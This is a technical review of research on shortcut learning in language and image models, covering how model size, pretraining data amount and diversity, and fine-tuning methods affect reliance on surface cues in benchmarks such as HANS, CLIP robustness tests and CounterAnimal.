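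The benefit depends on how hard the exceptions are. Tu and colleagues ran the same comparison on a task where models decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The test pairs swap words, as in "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" No pretrained model scored above 43%, and BERT-base did worse with pretraining (36.1%) than without it (40.6%). The training data had only 247 exceptions, and the test sentences were about twice as long as those in HANS. When the researchers trained models directly on about 12,000 such pairs, accuracy rose slowly to around 90%, whereas it quickly reached 100% with the same number of HANS pairs.

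### How much parameters add

Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned models in a wider range of sizes, including ALBERT. ALBERT is a variant of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer, so it has the depth of BERT-base with a tenth of the parameters.

| Model | Parameters | MultiNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | 67.4% | 50.0% |
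| BERT-mini | 11.3 million | 76.3% | 52.3% |
| BERT-small | 29.1 million | 78.4% | 51.1% |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 million | 80.0% | 52.0% |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 84.0% | 69.0% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 86.5% | 77.8% |
| ALBERT-base | 11 million | 84.2% | 69.2% |
| ALBERT-large | 17 million | 85.5% | 70.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 87.5% | 77.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 90.0% | 82.1% |

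HANS accuracy barely changed from BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, a tenfold increase in parameters, but rose quickly in larger models. Parameter count is still a poor predictor of accuracy, because ALBERT-base matches BERT-base with a tenth of the parameters, and RoBERTa-base matches BERT-large with about a third. Models that do about equally well on MultiNLI also do about equally well on HANS. The large models may therefore do better because they are better language models in general, and adding parameters is only one way to improve a language model.

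Small differences in the table mean little, because published HANS scores for BERT-base range from 50.0% to 62.5%, and Bhargava and colleagues got 54% with a standard training program and 69% with their own. Nonetheless, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, also found that larger models relied much less on word overlap in sentence inference, paraphrase detection and reading comprehension. They trace the difference to the pretrained models rather than to fine-tuning.

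### From one million to thirty billion words

None of these comparisons changes only the amount of text. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, came closer by pretraining RoBERTa themselves. They trained three models at each of four text sizes (1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words), using Wikipedia articles and self-published books. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, whose pretraining text they estimate at 30 billion words. All the models had the same 125-million-parameter architecture except those trained on 1 million words, which had 45 million parameters.

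They then fine-tuned every model on sentences whose labels fit two rules equally well. In one task, every sentence with label 1 has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", while sentences with label 0 have neither property. A model can reach perfect training accuracy by learning either the grammatical rule about the main verb or the surface rule about "the". Each test sentence has exactly one of the two properties, so the rules predict different labels. A score of 1 means the model always follows the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always follows the surface rule.

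These 20 tasks paired four grammatical features, such as whether the sentence has an irregular past-tense verb, with five surface features, such as whether it is in title case. Test sentences came from different templates than the training sentences, so memorizing a template would not help.

Warstadt and colleagues first checked that the models could learn each feature when nothing competed with it. Most could, even with little pretraining text, but models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on two of the four grammatical features. The researchers excluded a model's results for any feature on which it failed this check.

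When the two rules conflicted, only the public RoBERTa-base leaned towards the grammatical rule with any regularity, and even it often followed the surface rule. All the models pretrained on 1 billion words or less mostly followed the surface rule, even though they could detect the grammatical feature. Similarly, the bird classifiers given images with misleading backgrounds recognized the birds but relied too much on the background.

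To measure how strong the preference was, Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with exceptions to the surface rule. In a training set of 10,000 sentences, that is 10, 30 or 100 exceptions.

| Pretraining text | Exceptions needed before the grammatical rule takes over |
|---|---|
| 1 million words (smaller network) | More than 100 |
| 10 million words | Between 30 and 100 |
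| 100 million words | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion words | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion words | Already part of the way there with none |

The thresholds combine all 20 tasks, which varied a lot. Models of every kind tended not to use sentence length as a cue, and most followed the grammatical rule instead even when the training data contained no exceptions. They relied heavily on title case. When title case competed with irregular past-tense verbs, the models pretrained on 1 billion words needed 100 exceptions to reliably follow the grammatical rule, while RoBERTa-base needed 10. RoBERTa-base also usually followed a grammatical rule over the word "the", even when "the" matched every label.

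The step from 100 million to 1 billion words gives the clearest evidence that the text itself matters. In each of these groups, two of the three models had the same batch size and limit on training steps, so they differed mainly in the variety of text available. The step from 1 billion to 30 billion is the largest but the least controlled, because the public model's text included news and web pages and its developers used a different training setup.

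Both rules fit every training sentence in the version without exceptions, so that version measures which rule a network prefers as well as how much it relies on shortcuts. To a person, checking for the word "the" is simpler than finding the main verb, and more pretraining text weakened the preference for this simpler-looking rule. But the grammatical rule may also have become simpler for the network, because a network that already keeps track of main verbs may need only a small change to its weights to classify sentences by them.

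### Depth, and the kind of text

Other researchers have studied a harder grammatical rule. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, English speakers move the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front: "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A linear rule would move whichever auxiliary comes first, giving "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The two rules agree on simple sentences, so researchers train a model on sentences where both work and test it on sentences like the unicorn example, where they give different answers. In earlier work, models without pretraining failed to learn the main-clause rule from such data, while some pretrained models succeeded.

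In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) studied which aspects of pretraining matter. They fine-tuned versions of T5, a language model that learns by filling in missing stretches of text, to form questions and to turn active sentences into passive ones. All the versions were pretrained on the same text, about 34 billion words from the web. Parameter count correlated only moderately with accuracy on the test sentences (0.51 for questions and 0.75 for passives).

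They also compared models that differ from T5-base in only one dimension. They rescaled the parameter counts to the same range as the accuracies and fitted a line to accuracy against parameter count. The slope was 0.70 when the extra parameters came from more layers, 0.25 when they came from wider feed-forward layers, and 0.13 when they came from larger internal representations. A wide T5 with 4 encoder and 4 decoder layers had more parameters than a narrow one with 12 of each, but did no better on questions and significantly worse on passives.

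In Hermann and colleagues' small networks, by contrast, adding layers increased shortcut bias. Those networks had no pretraining, and the shortcut had a stronger signal in the data. Mueller and Linzen suggest that a deeper network can apply grammatical operations one after another, which suits sentences with clauses inside clauses.

The kind of pretraining text also seems to matter, not just the amount. Researchers pretrained T5 models on 5 million words of speech to children and on about 10 million words of Wikipedia. They report that the speech to children, which uses simpler language, produced a preference for structural rules with an order of magnitude less data than web text or Wikipedia.

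Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, kept the architecture fixed and changed the composition of the training data. They trained small networks from scratch on artificial sentences with a vocabulary of 72 words, and repeated each experiment with 50 random starts. The important training examples were center-embedded sentences, in which a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are here". Without such a clause, a network can mostly predict the verb from the word just before it. An embedded clause can have any length, so the network has to keep track of the subject.

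The question task cannot include center-embedded sentences, because the two rules would disagree on them, so Qin and colleagues put them in a second task, in which the network only copied statements. None of the 50 networks learned the structural rule when there was no copying task or when the copied statements had no embedded clauses. Most learned it when all the copied statements had embedded clauses. Whichever rule it learned, every network had perfect accuracy on new sentences of the kind it was trained on.

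When the data mixed both kinds of statement, the outcome depended heavily on chance. Some networks settled on one rule and ended with 0% or 100% on the test sentences, while others swung between the two throughout training. Qin and colleagues also found that data with few distinct sentence structures led networks to memorize particular patterns instead of adopting either rule. Because chance mattered this much, the other experiments call for caution. Warstadt and colleagues had three models for each amount of text, and Mueller and Linzen pretrained each of their own configurations once.

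The two findings on data are hard to reconcile. Speech to children is simpler than Wikipedia and presumably has fewer center-embedded sentences, yet it taught the structural rule with less text. Qin and colleagues trained networks from scratch on an artificial grammar, where only sentences with embedded clauses ruled out a linear strategy. Natural speech may contain other evidence of sentence structure, and its short sentences may be easier to learn from.

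### Current models

Pretraining newer models on far more text has not removed the problem. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied a shortcut that links sentence pattern to subject area. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model pretrained on trillions of tokens, on statements that connect pairs such as Paris and France. All statements about one type of relation, such as a country or a musical genre, had the same sequence of parts of speech. They then tested the models on the same pairs in a sentence pattern from another subject area.

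| Parameters | Own pattern | Pattern from another area | Own area, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.84 |

Scores fell about as much at 13 billion parameters as at 1 billion when a statement used a sentence pattern from another area. Replacing key words with their opposites barely lowered scores as long as the pattern stayed the same. Shaib and colleagues conclude that neither size nor post-training reduces the reliance on sentence pattern. Larger models were much better at reworded statements within the same area, so they learned more than the pattern. Every relation in the fine-tuning data had a single pattern, so the data contained no exceptions. The results of Tu and colleagues suggest that size and pretraining help little in that situation.

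Results are less uniform for the models that Shaib and colleagues did not fine-tune in this way. On a sentence-inference task, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2's score dropped from 0.61 to 0.46 when the instruction had a pattern from another area. The score of Llama-4-Maverick, a much larger model, dropped only from 0.84 to 0.81. The two models also differ in many other ways, so we can't tell whether size explains the difference.

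Word overlap still affects recent models. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal representation of a sentence is closer to that of a paraphrase or to that of a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, the sentence with similar words was often closer, at every depth of the network and both before and after post-training. Post-training helped mainly in the later layers. Models specialized for comparing sentences handled changed names almost perfectly but struggled with changed attributes and relations. These tests measure distances between representations, so a model could still answer correctly when asked whether two sentences mean the same thing.

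### What more text changes at a fixed size

With a fixed architecture, a model pretrained on more text needs fewer exceptions before it gives up a surface rule. Describing which 10 of 10,000 sentences break a rule takes about 110 bits, compared with about 290 bits for 30 sentences and 800 for 100. If fine-tuning always picked the rule with the shorter total description, including its exceptions, the surface rule alone would be 290 to 800 bits shorter than the grammatical one for models pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words. The difference would be 110 to 290 bits for models pretrained on 1 billion words and close to zero for RoBERTa-base. These figures give only a rough scale because networks do not always choose the shorter description, as the slab experiments showed.

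The effect is slow, since a hundredfold increase in text, from 10 million to 1 billion words, lowered the threshold by one step. It is also limited, because even models pretrained on trillions of tokens can rely on the surface pattern when the fine-tuning data contain no exceptions. The best-controlled evidence stops at 1 billion words. The experiments on embedded clauses and speech to children suggest that the kinds of sentences can matter as much as their number.

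## Web-trained image models: size, data quantity and data diversity compared

In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP improved the out-of-distribution accuracy of image models by a large margin. It differed from earlier models in the amount of data, the source of the data and the kind of training. Researchers have since tried to work out which of these differences mattered, and whether the number of parameters did.

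### Accuracy beyond the trend

To calculate effective robustness, researchers take many models trained on ImageNet and fit a curve, β, that predicts accuracy on a changed test set from accuracy on ImageNet. For a new model f:

effective robustness = (accuracy of f on the changed test set) − β(accuracy of f on ImageNet)

ImageNetV2, for example, is a second test set collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. People do about equally well on both, but most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points, so β(75%) is about 63%. The CLIP models lost only about 6 points, so one that scores 75% on ImageNet would get about 69% on ImageNetV2, an effective robustness of 6 points. An ordinary model that improved to about 81% on ImageNet might also reach 69% on ImageNetV2, but its effective robustness would still be zero.

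CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, which OpenAI trained on 400 million web images with their captions. Training pulls the outputs for an image and its caption together and pushes those for mismatched pairs apart. To classify a photograph without further training on the task, which is called zero-shot classification, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel" and picks the closest. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, zero-shot CLIP models shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on changed test sets by up to 75%.

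Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet shrinks that advantage, according to *Interpreting CLIP* (2023). The changed test sets contained natural variation, such as sketches, artworks and objects in unusual positions, and *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP generally did no better than standard models on other kinds of change.

### Captions, prompts and the source of the images

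In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution (which images it contains and how often), the captions, the phrases used for classification, and the training objective.

To test the effect of the captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained a small CLIP model on the images with this text and an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels, using the same image network for both. On most of the changed test sets, the two models followed the same trend, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the small CLIP model from OpenAI's trained text network raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

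Fang and colleagues then did the reverse, keeping the images from YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images, and discarding nearly all of the text. CLIP training on this dataset does give effective robustness. They took a network trained on the images alone, by matching altered copies of the same picture, and fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the changed test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. Its effective robustness was also similar.

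The phrases made little difference to robustness. Fang and colleagues tried over a hundred combinations of wordings and class names, including some padded with random words. Effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell substantially, and mixing a model's predictions with random guesses had the same effect. Three training methods with objectives like CLIP's gave little or no effective robustness when applied to ImageNet images alone.

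Fang and colleagues ruled out the size of the training set as the source of effective robustness by citing earlier experiments rather than varying it themselves. In those experiments, training on a random subset of the data lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. CLIP's developers had already found that the model's architecture and size did not affect effective robustness. Fang and colleagues therefore credit the greater diversity of the training distribution.

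The experiments support the conclusion about the distribution well, but they did not measure diversity. YFCC's pictures came from Flickr, and so did most of ImageNet's, so the main difference between the two is probably how people selected the images. The result on random subsets applies narrowly, because a random subset keeps the same mix of images, whereas in practice people often enlarge a dataset by adding new sources.

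### Mixing sources

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested what new sources add by training CLIP models with the same ResNet-50 image network on six collections of 5 to 15 million captioned images. The sources included Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and LAION, which is collected from the web at large. No source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows household objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles.

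Training on a mixture of two image sources gave a less robust model than training on the better source alone. A model trained on 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION had robustness between that of models trained on 15 million images from either one. Using all 30 million images gave the same robustness trend as the 15 million mixture, so doubling the data made no difference to it.

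Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a simple classifier that looks for one direction in noisy data. Its accuracy on a test set is

accuracy = Φ(c × √(n/d) / ξ)

Φ converts a distance along a bell curve into a probability, n is the number of training examples, d is the number of input coordinates, and ξ reflects the randomness of the training method. The constant c depends on how closely the test data resemble the training data and how noisy both are. Only c differs between two test sets, so the ratio between their accuracies, once converted with the inverse of Φ, stays the same whatever the amount of data or the training method.

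Suppose this ratio is 0.6, and a model scores 84.1% on the ordinary test and 72.6% on the changed one. Four times as much data would raise the scores to 97.7% and 88.5%. The gap shrinks from about 12 points to about 9, but the model stays on the same trend line, so its effective robustness has not changed. A smaller drop in accuracy therefore does not by itself show that a model relies less on a shortcut.

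In the same theory, using a more robust model to filter training data makes the next model more robust. LAION's creators did something similar when they used CLIP to discard images that did not match their captions. Most of the experiments used no more than 15 million images. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the trends hold at larger scale, because others had found that CLIP models trained on 15 million images or fewer follow the same robustness trend as OpenAI's.

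### Texture and shape

A test that sets texture against shape gives more direct evidence of which features a model uses than effective robustness does. Each image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The standard set has 1,280 such images, made from 160 object pictures and 48 textures. Shape bias is the percentage of shape matches among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. A model that answers by shape for 300 images, by texture for 700 and by neither for 280 has a shape bias of 30%.

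*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2018) concluded that image networks of the time relied too much on texture. The strongest evidence that scale changes this came from Google's ViT-22B, which has 21.7 billion parameters. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa et al., 2023) reported that it had a shape bias of 87%, the highest until then. *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (2021) had measured a shape bias of about 26% for a ResNet-50 and 55% for a model with 304 million parameters.

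ResNet-50 and ViT-22B differ in much more than size. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the whole picture. ViT-22B is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and relates them to one another through attention, as language models do with words. Google trained ViT-22B on about 4 billion images with labels from 30,000 categories, over 3,000 times as many images as ImageNet's training set has. Djolonga and colleagues also changed the design to keep training fast and stable, for example by normalizing signals inside the attention layers.

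Several of these differences affect shape bias by themselves:

- Architecture: the 2021 comparison found that vision transformers favoured shape more than convolutional networks did. A transformer with about a fifth of ResNet-50's parameters had a shape bias of 29%, slightly above ResNet-50's, and there was no relationship with parameter count across the models.
- Training data and method: in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023), CLIP models had a shape bias 7% and 12% higher than models of the same two architectures trained on labels.
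- Patch size: *FlexiViT* (2022) found that larger patches raise shape bias, mainly because the model recognises textures less well, not because it recognises shapes better.

Patch size cannot explain ViT-22B's high score, because its patches are fairly small (14 by 14 pixels), though patch size can distort comparisons among smaller models. A comparison on fixed data gives little evidence that model size alone has an effect. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021), ResNets trained on the same 300 million images did not rank by size on shape accuracy, although they did in all the other tests.

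ViT-22B also did well under changed conditions. With a simple classifier on its fixed features, it scored 89.5% on ImageNet and 74.3% on ObjectNet, compared with 89.3% and 71.5% for a model with 3.9 billion parameters. Djolonga and colleagues found that out-of-distribution accuracy rose in line with ImageNet accuracy across model sizes. The step from 3.9 billion parameters to ViT-22B looks like an exception, but ImageNet accuracy has almost stopped rising at this level, so it is a poor baseline for measuring effective robustness.

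### Backgrounds that mislead CLIP

Commonly used distribution-shift test sets are derived from ImageNet, so they may miss the shortcuts in web data. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built the CounterAnimal test around CLIP's weaknesses. They collected animal photographs from the nature site iNaturalist, removed unclear ones and labeled the backgrounds by hand. They ran one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on 400 million LAION images, and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the highest-accuracy background form the "easy" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background form the "hard" group. The final set covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The ViT-B/32 model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only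 70.9% on grass.

The table shows the drop in accuracy from easy to hard photographs, in percentage points, for CLIP models that others had already trained. Names such as ViT-B/32 give the size of the image network and the width of its patches in pixels. The sizes, from smallest to largest, are B (base), L, H, G and bigG. The number in a dataset's name is the approximate number of images. DataComp and DFN are more strictly filtered than the other datasets.

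| Image network | LAION-400M | LAION-2B | OpenAI (400M) | DataComp-1B | DFN-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 20.9 | 20.0 | 16.5 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 17.6 | 16.0 | 15.1 | 9.4 | 10.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | – | 12.6 | – | – | – |
| ViT-G/14 | – | 13.5 | – | – | – |
| ViT-bigG/14 | – | 10.6 | – | – | – |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust and that more data alone does not help. The table shows both patterns. With the data fixed at LAION-2B, the drop nearly halves from the smallest model to the largest. Training on five times as many LAION images reduces it by only one or two points, and OpenAI's 400 million images give a smaller drop than LAION's 2 billion. Filtering the data reduces the drop about as much as using a considerably larger model. The first step up in model size also changes the patch size, but the drop still falls, though not at every step,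 from L to bigG, where the patch size stays the same.

However, a smaller drop can come from higher accuracy in general. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for effective robustness, but a comparison with the ImageNet models they tested gives some reason for doubt:

| Model | Training data | Easy photographs | Hard photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% |
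| VGG-11 | ImageNet | 73.4% | 56.1% |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% |
| ConvNeXt-S | ImageNet | 88.3% | 80.0% |

The smallest and largest CLIP models each score about three points lower on the hard photographs than an ImageNet model with similar accuracy on the easy ones. The larger CLIP model loses much less accuracy between the easy and hard photographs, but so does the more accurate ImageNet model. This comparison is rough because it uses only two pairs, and ImageNet models with similar easy scores can differ by a few points on the hard photographs. Still, it suggests that increasing CLIP's size mostly moves it along the same trend as the ImageNet models.

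ImageNet models lose between 8 and 20 points on CounterAnimal, although its photographs were not chosen to mislead them. The hard photographs may therefore be harder for reasons other than the models' reliance on backgrounds. A vulture in a tree, for example, is probably less visible than one against the sky. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) likewise argues that reliance on backgrounds cannot be the only cause of the drops.

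Evidence from Waterbirds also suggests that a large amount of data is not enough to stop a model from relying on the background. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land. CLIPpy, a modified version trained on 12 million images instead of 400 million, was less sensitive to the background. The two models also differ in design, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the smaller dataset.

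Wang and colleagues agree with Fang and colleagues that CLIP's robustness does not come from its training objective. They prove that a simplified CLIP with linear networks learns to match captions with backgrounds when the two are strongly correlated. They also fine-tuned CLIP on pictures in which 80% of each class had the same background colour, and found that using CLIP's objective made the model no more robust to new colours than ordinary fine-tuning did.

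### Sensitivity to fine detail

None of these tests measures simplicity bias itself. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* tries to do so for CLIP models by comparing their sensitivity to coarse and fine detail. An image's low frequencies are gradual changes, such as the shading of a sky, and its high frequencies are fine details, such as the edges of individual hairs. The researchers take two images from different classes and blend one frequency band of the second into the first in small steps, leaving the other bands unchanged. To calculate the model's sensitivity to that band, they add up how much its scores change along the way and divide by the distance between the two images in that band. A higher ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency sensitivity indicates a stronger simplicity bias.

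After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the ratios for three OpenAI models were:

| Image network | Low-frequency sensitivity | High-frequency sensitivity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.28 | 2.06 | 1.59 |
| ResNet-101 | 4.24 | 7.45 | 0.57 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.64 | 0.83 | 3.18 |

These figures do not test the effect of size. The researchers chose the two ResNets because they are similar in size, and the third model has a different architecture. All three were pretrained on the same data, so the comparison cannot show how data affects the ratio. The order of the ResNets also depends on fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the published sensitivities on CIFAR-10 give a ratio of about 0.8 for ResNet-50 and 1.1 for ResNet-101, and the researchers describe the deeper pretrained model as having the stronger bias.

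Changing the activation function adds no parameters but can change the ratio just as much. Replacing the ReLU with a smoother function raised ResNet-50's ratio from 1.59 to as much as 2.42 and ResNet-101's from 0.57 to 1.34. A moderately smoother function also raised ResNet-50's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two newer versions of its test set from 90.7% to 92.1%, so a stronger simplicity bias helped on that task.

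### A test that separates size from data

| Study | Varied | Held fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Captions, phrases, objective, source of images | Image network within the main comparisons | Effective robustness changed substantially only with the source |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Sources and mixtures; 15 or 30 million images | ResNet-50 image network | Mixtures fell between their sources; doubling the data changed nothing |
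| *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* | Size of ResNets | 300 million training images | Shape accuracy did not rank by size |
| Djolonga and colleagues | Size, with some changes in design and patch size | Method of testing | Accuracy under changed conditions rose with ImageNet accuracy; shape bias of 87% |
| Wang and colleagues | Size | LAION-2B data | Smaller drop on hard backgrounds, along with higher accuracy |
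| Wang and colleagues | Training dataset | Image network | No consistent gain from more data; smaller drop with filtered data |
| *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* | Depth and architecture | Pretraining data | Order of the ResNets changed with fine-tuning |

To separate the effects of model size, data quantity and data diversity, researchers would need to vary each independently. Three levels of each would require 27 models. All should have the same design and patch size, with a learning rate tuned for each model size. Random subsets of one dataset would vary the quantity without changing the mix. To vary diversity, the researchers would draw the same number of images from one, three or six sources. Because some sources are better than others, they would also need to train a model on each source alone. Otherwise, the effect of a poor source could be mistaken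 for a harmful effect of diversity.

Researchers would also have to decide how long to train each model. If every model trains for the same number of steps, those with small datasets go through each image more often. If every model goes through its data the same number of times, those with small datasets train for fewer steps. Testing both options would double the number of models. The computing power required is a serious obstacle, since OpenAI needed 592 graphics processors for 18 days to train its largest ResNet-based CLIP model on 400 million images.

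Existing experiments cover only some combinations of model size, data quantity and data diversity. Djolonga and colleagues report results for two smaller vision transformers trained on different-sized subsets of Google's images for different numbers of steps, so they vary model size and data quantity but not diversity. Wang and colleagues cover five model sizes on one dataset and five datasets at two model sizes. Their datasets differ in quantity, source and filtering at the same time, because they had to use existing models.

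*From What to How* (2025) uses a different test of shortcuts on CLIP models of several sizes. It searched for internal components that contributed more than expected to a confident classification, and found over 220 cases where the model responded to the wrong thing, for example because "crane" can mean a bird or a machine, or because an image contained misleading written words. It then measured how well each model ranked true examples of a class above these misleading images and above images from unrelated classes. Larger models did better on both, so their improvement on misleading images could come from better recognition in general. The same problem affects the comparison of sizes on CounterAnimal.

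## Fine-tuning: how much of the robustness from pretraining survives

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet removes part of its advantage under distribution shift. Most people fine-tune a pretrained network before they use it, so the robustness from more parameters or more pretraining data only helps them if it survives this step. Fine-tuning can damage the network's useful features, and the fine-tuning data can contain its own shortcuts.

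### A peak partway through fine-tuning

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Most of the networks were ResNets that Google had pretrained on ImageNet, a larger version of ImageNet, or JFT, an internal collection of 300 million images. They fine-tuned these networks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and tested them on sets such as CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in nearly the same way as CIFAR-10.

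Networks trained from random weights never had much effective robustness, meaning accuracy on shifted data beyond what their accuracy on the original distribution predicts. In pretrained networks it rose during fine-tuning, peaked and then fell, and on ImageNetV2 it was gone by the end. A large model pretrained on JFT lost all of it on ImageNetV2 but still had some on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of ImageNet objects.

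Accuracy under changed conditions kept improving during fine-tuning while effective robustness fell. The curve that Andreassen and colleagues fitted to ordinary models predicts about 73% on CIFAR-10.1 for a model with 85% on CIFAR-10, and 88% for one with 95%. A network that went from 85% on CIFAR-10 and 76% on CIFAR-10.1 to 95% and 88% would gain 12 points on CIFAR-10.1, but its effective robustness, which is its lead over the curve, would drop from about three points to zero.

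At their peak, the pretrained networks also got different images right than ordinary models did. Every ordinary model in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images, and the best robust network got 10% of these right, or 237 images. After full fine-tuning, its predictions overlapped with those of ordinary models about as much as the ordinary models' predictions overlapped with one another.

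Experiments don't support the idea that networks lose robustness during fine-tuning because they forget their pretraining data. When Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures back into the training data kept that accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness. Changing the learning rate or the loss function, or training only the last layer, made little difference to the overall pattern.

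### Feature distortion

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proposed a different mechanism. They treat a network as layers that compute features, followed by a last layer that turns the features into an answer. The last layer usually starts from random weights or zeros, because the new task has its own labels. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the layers together, while last-layer training keeps the features fixed.

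A network with three weights can show the problem. Suppose the right answer is the sum of two inputs, x₁ + x₂. The pretrained layer computes the feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with both weights at 1, so the feature already equals the right answer, and the last layer multiplies it by v. In the fine-tuning data, x₂ is always 0. Training only the last layer raises v from 0 to 1, and the network is then right for every input, including those with a nonzero x₂.

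Full fine-tuning raises v and b₁ together and stops when v × b₁ = 1. With very small steps, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1, so v ends at about 0.79 and b₁ at about 1.27. The weight b₂ never changes, because x₂ is always 0 in the training data and so its gradient is 0. The network fits the training data perfectly, but for the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 it gives 0.79 instead of 1. Stopping earlier would not help, because v is even lower before that point. If v had started at 1, there would have been no error to correct, and b₁ would not have changed.

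Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion: training changes the features in the directions that the data cover and leaves the others alone, so a single last layer no longer suits both. For two-layer linear networks whose inputs have more directions than the training data cover, they prove a lower bound on the error under changed conditions, which holds at every moment of full fine-tuning:

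√error ≥ √σ × [(cos θ / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε]

Here σ is the smallest amount by which the new data vary in any direction, and θ is the largest angle between the pretrained features and the directions missing from the training data. The number of features is k, the size of the correct weights is ‖w‖, φ measures how wrong the last layer is at the start, and ε is the error in the pretrained features. The bound rises with φ, so the harm comes from a poor starting point for the last layer. When ε is large, the bound is uninformative. Kumar and colleagues also prove that as ε approaches zero, the error of last-layer training becomes negligible compared with the error of full fine-tuning.

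Their remedy is to train the last layer first, then fine-tune the whole network. They tested it on six image datasets, with ten test sets that differed from the training data, using ResNet-50s and one CLIP vision transformer. In one test, networks trained on sketches had to classify photographs, paintings and clip art. In another, networks trained on satellite images of North America had to classify images of Africa and Europe.

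| Method | Average accuracy, ordinary test data | Average accuracy, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer first, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Three of the ten changed test sets account for almost 90% of the gap between full fine-tuning and last-layer training. In the sketch task, for example, full fine-tuning reached 55.5% accuracy and last-layer training 79.7%. Full fine-tuning did better on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which closely imitate the original test sets. Last-layer training does not guarantee effective robustness, since Andreassen and colleagues found none on ImageNetV2 for a CLIP model with a newly trained last layer.

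The evidence for the mechanism is mixed. As the theory predicts, full fine-tuning was still less accurate than last-layer training (61.3% against 67.1%) when Kumar and colleagues chose the best stopping point for each method using the changed test data. But on pictures of animals, fine-tuning moved a network's features 13% further for familiar kinds of picture than for unfamiliar ones (0.0188 against 0.0167), whereas in the linear theory the features in the missing directions don't move at all. Training the last layer first reduced both movements nearly twentyfold. Limiting the movement clearly helped, but it is less clear from these measurements whether the unevenness of the movement caused the loss of accuracy.

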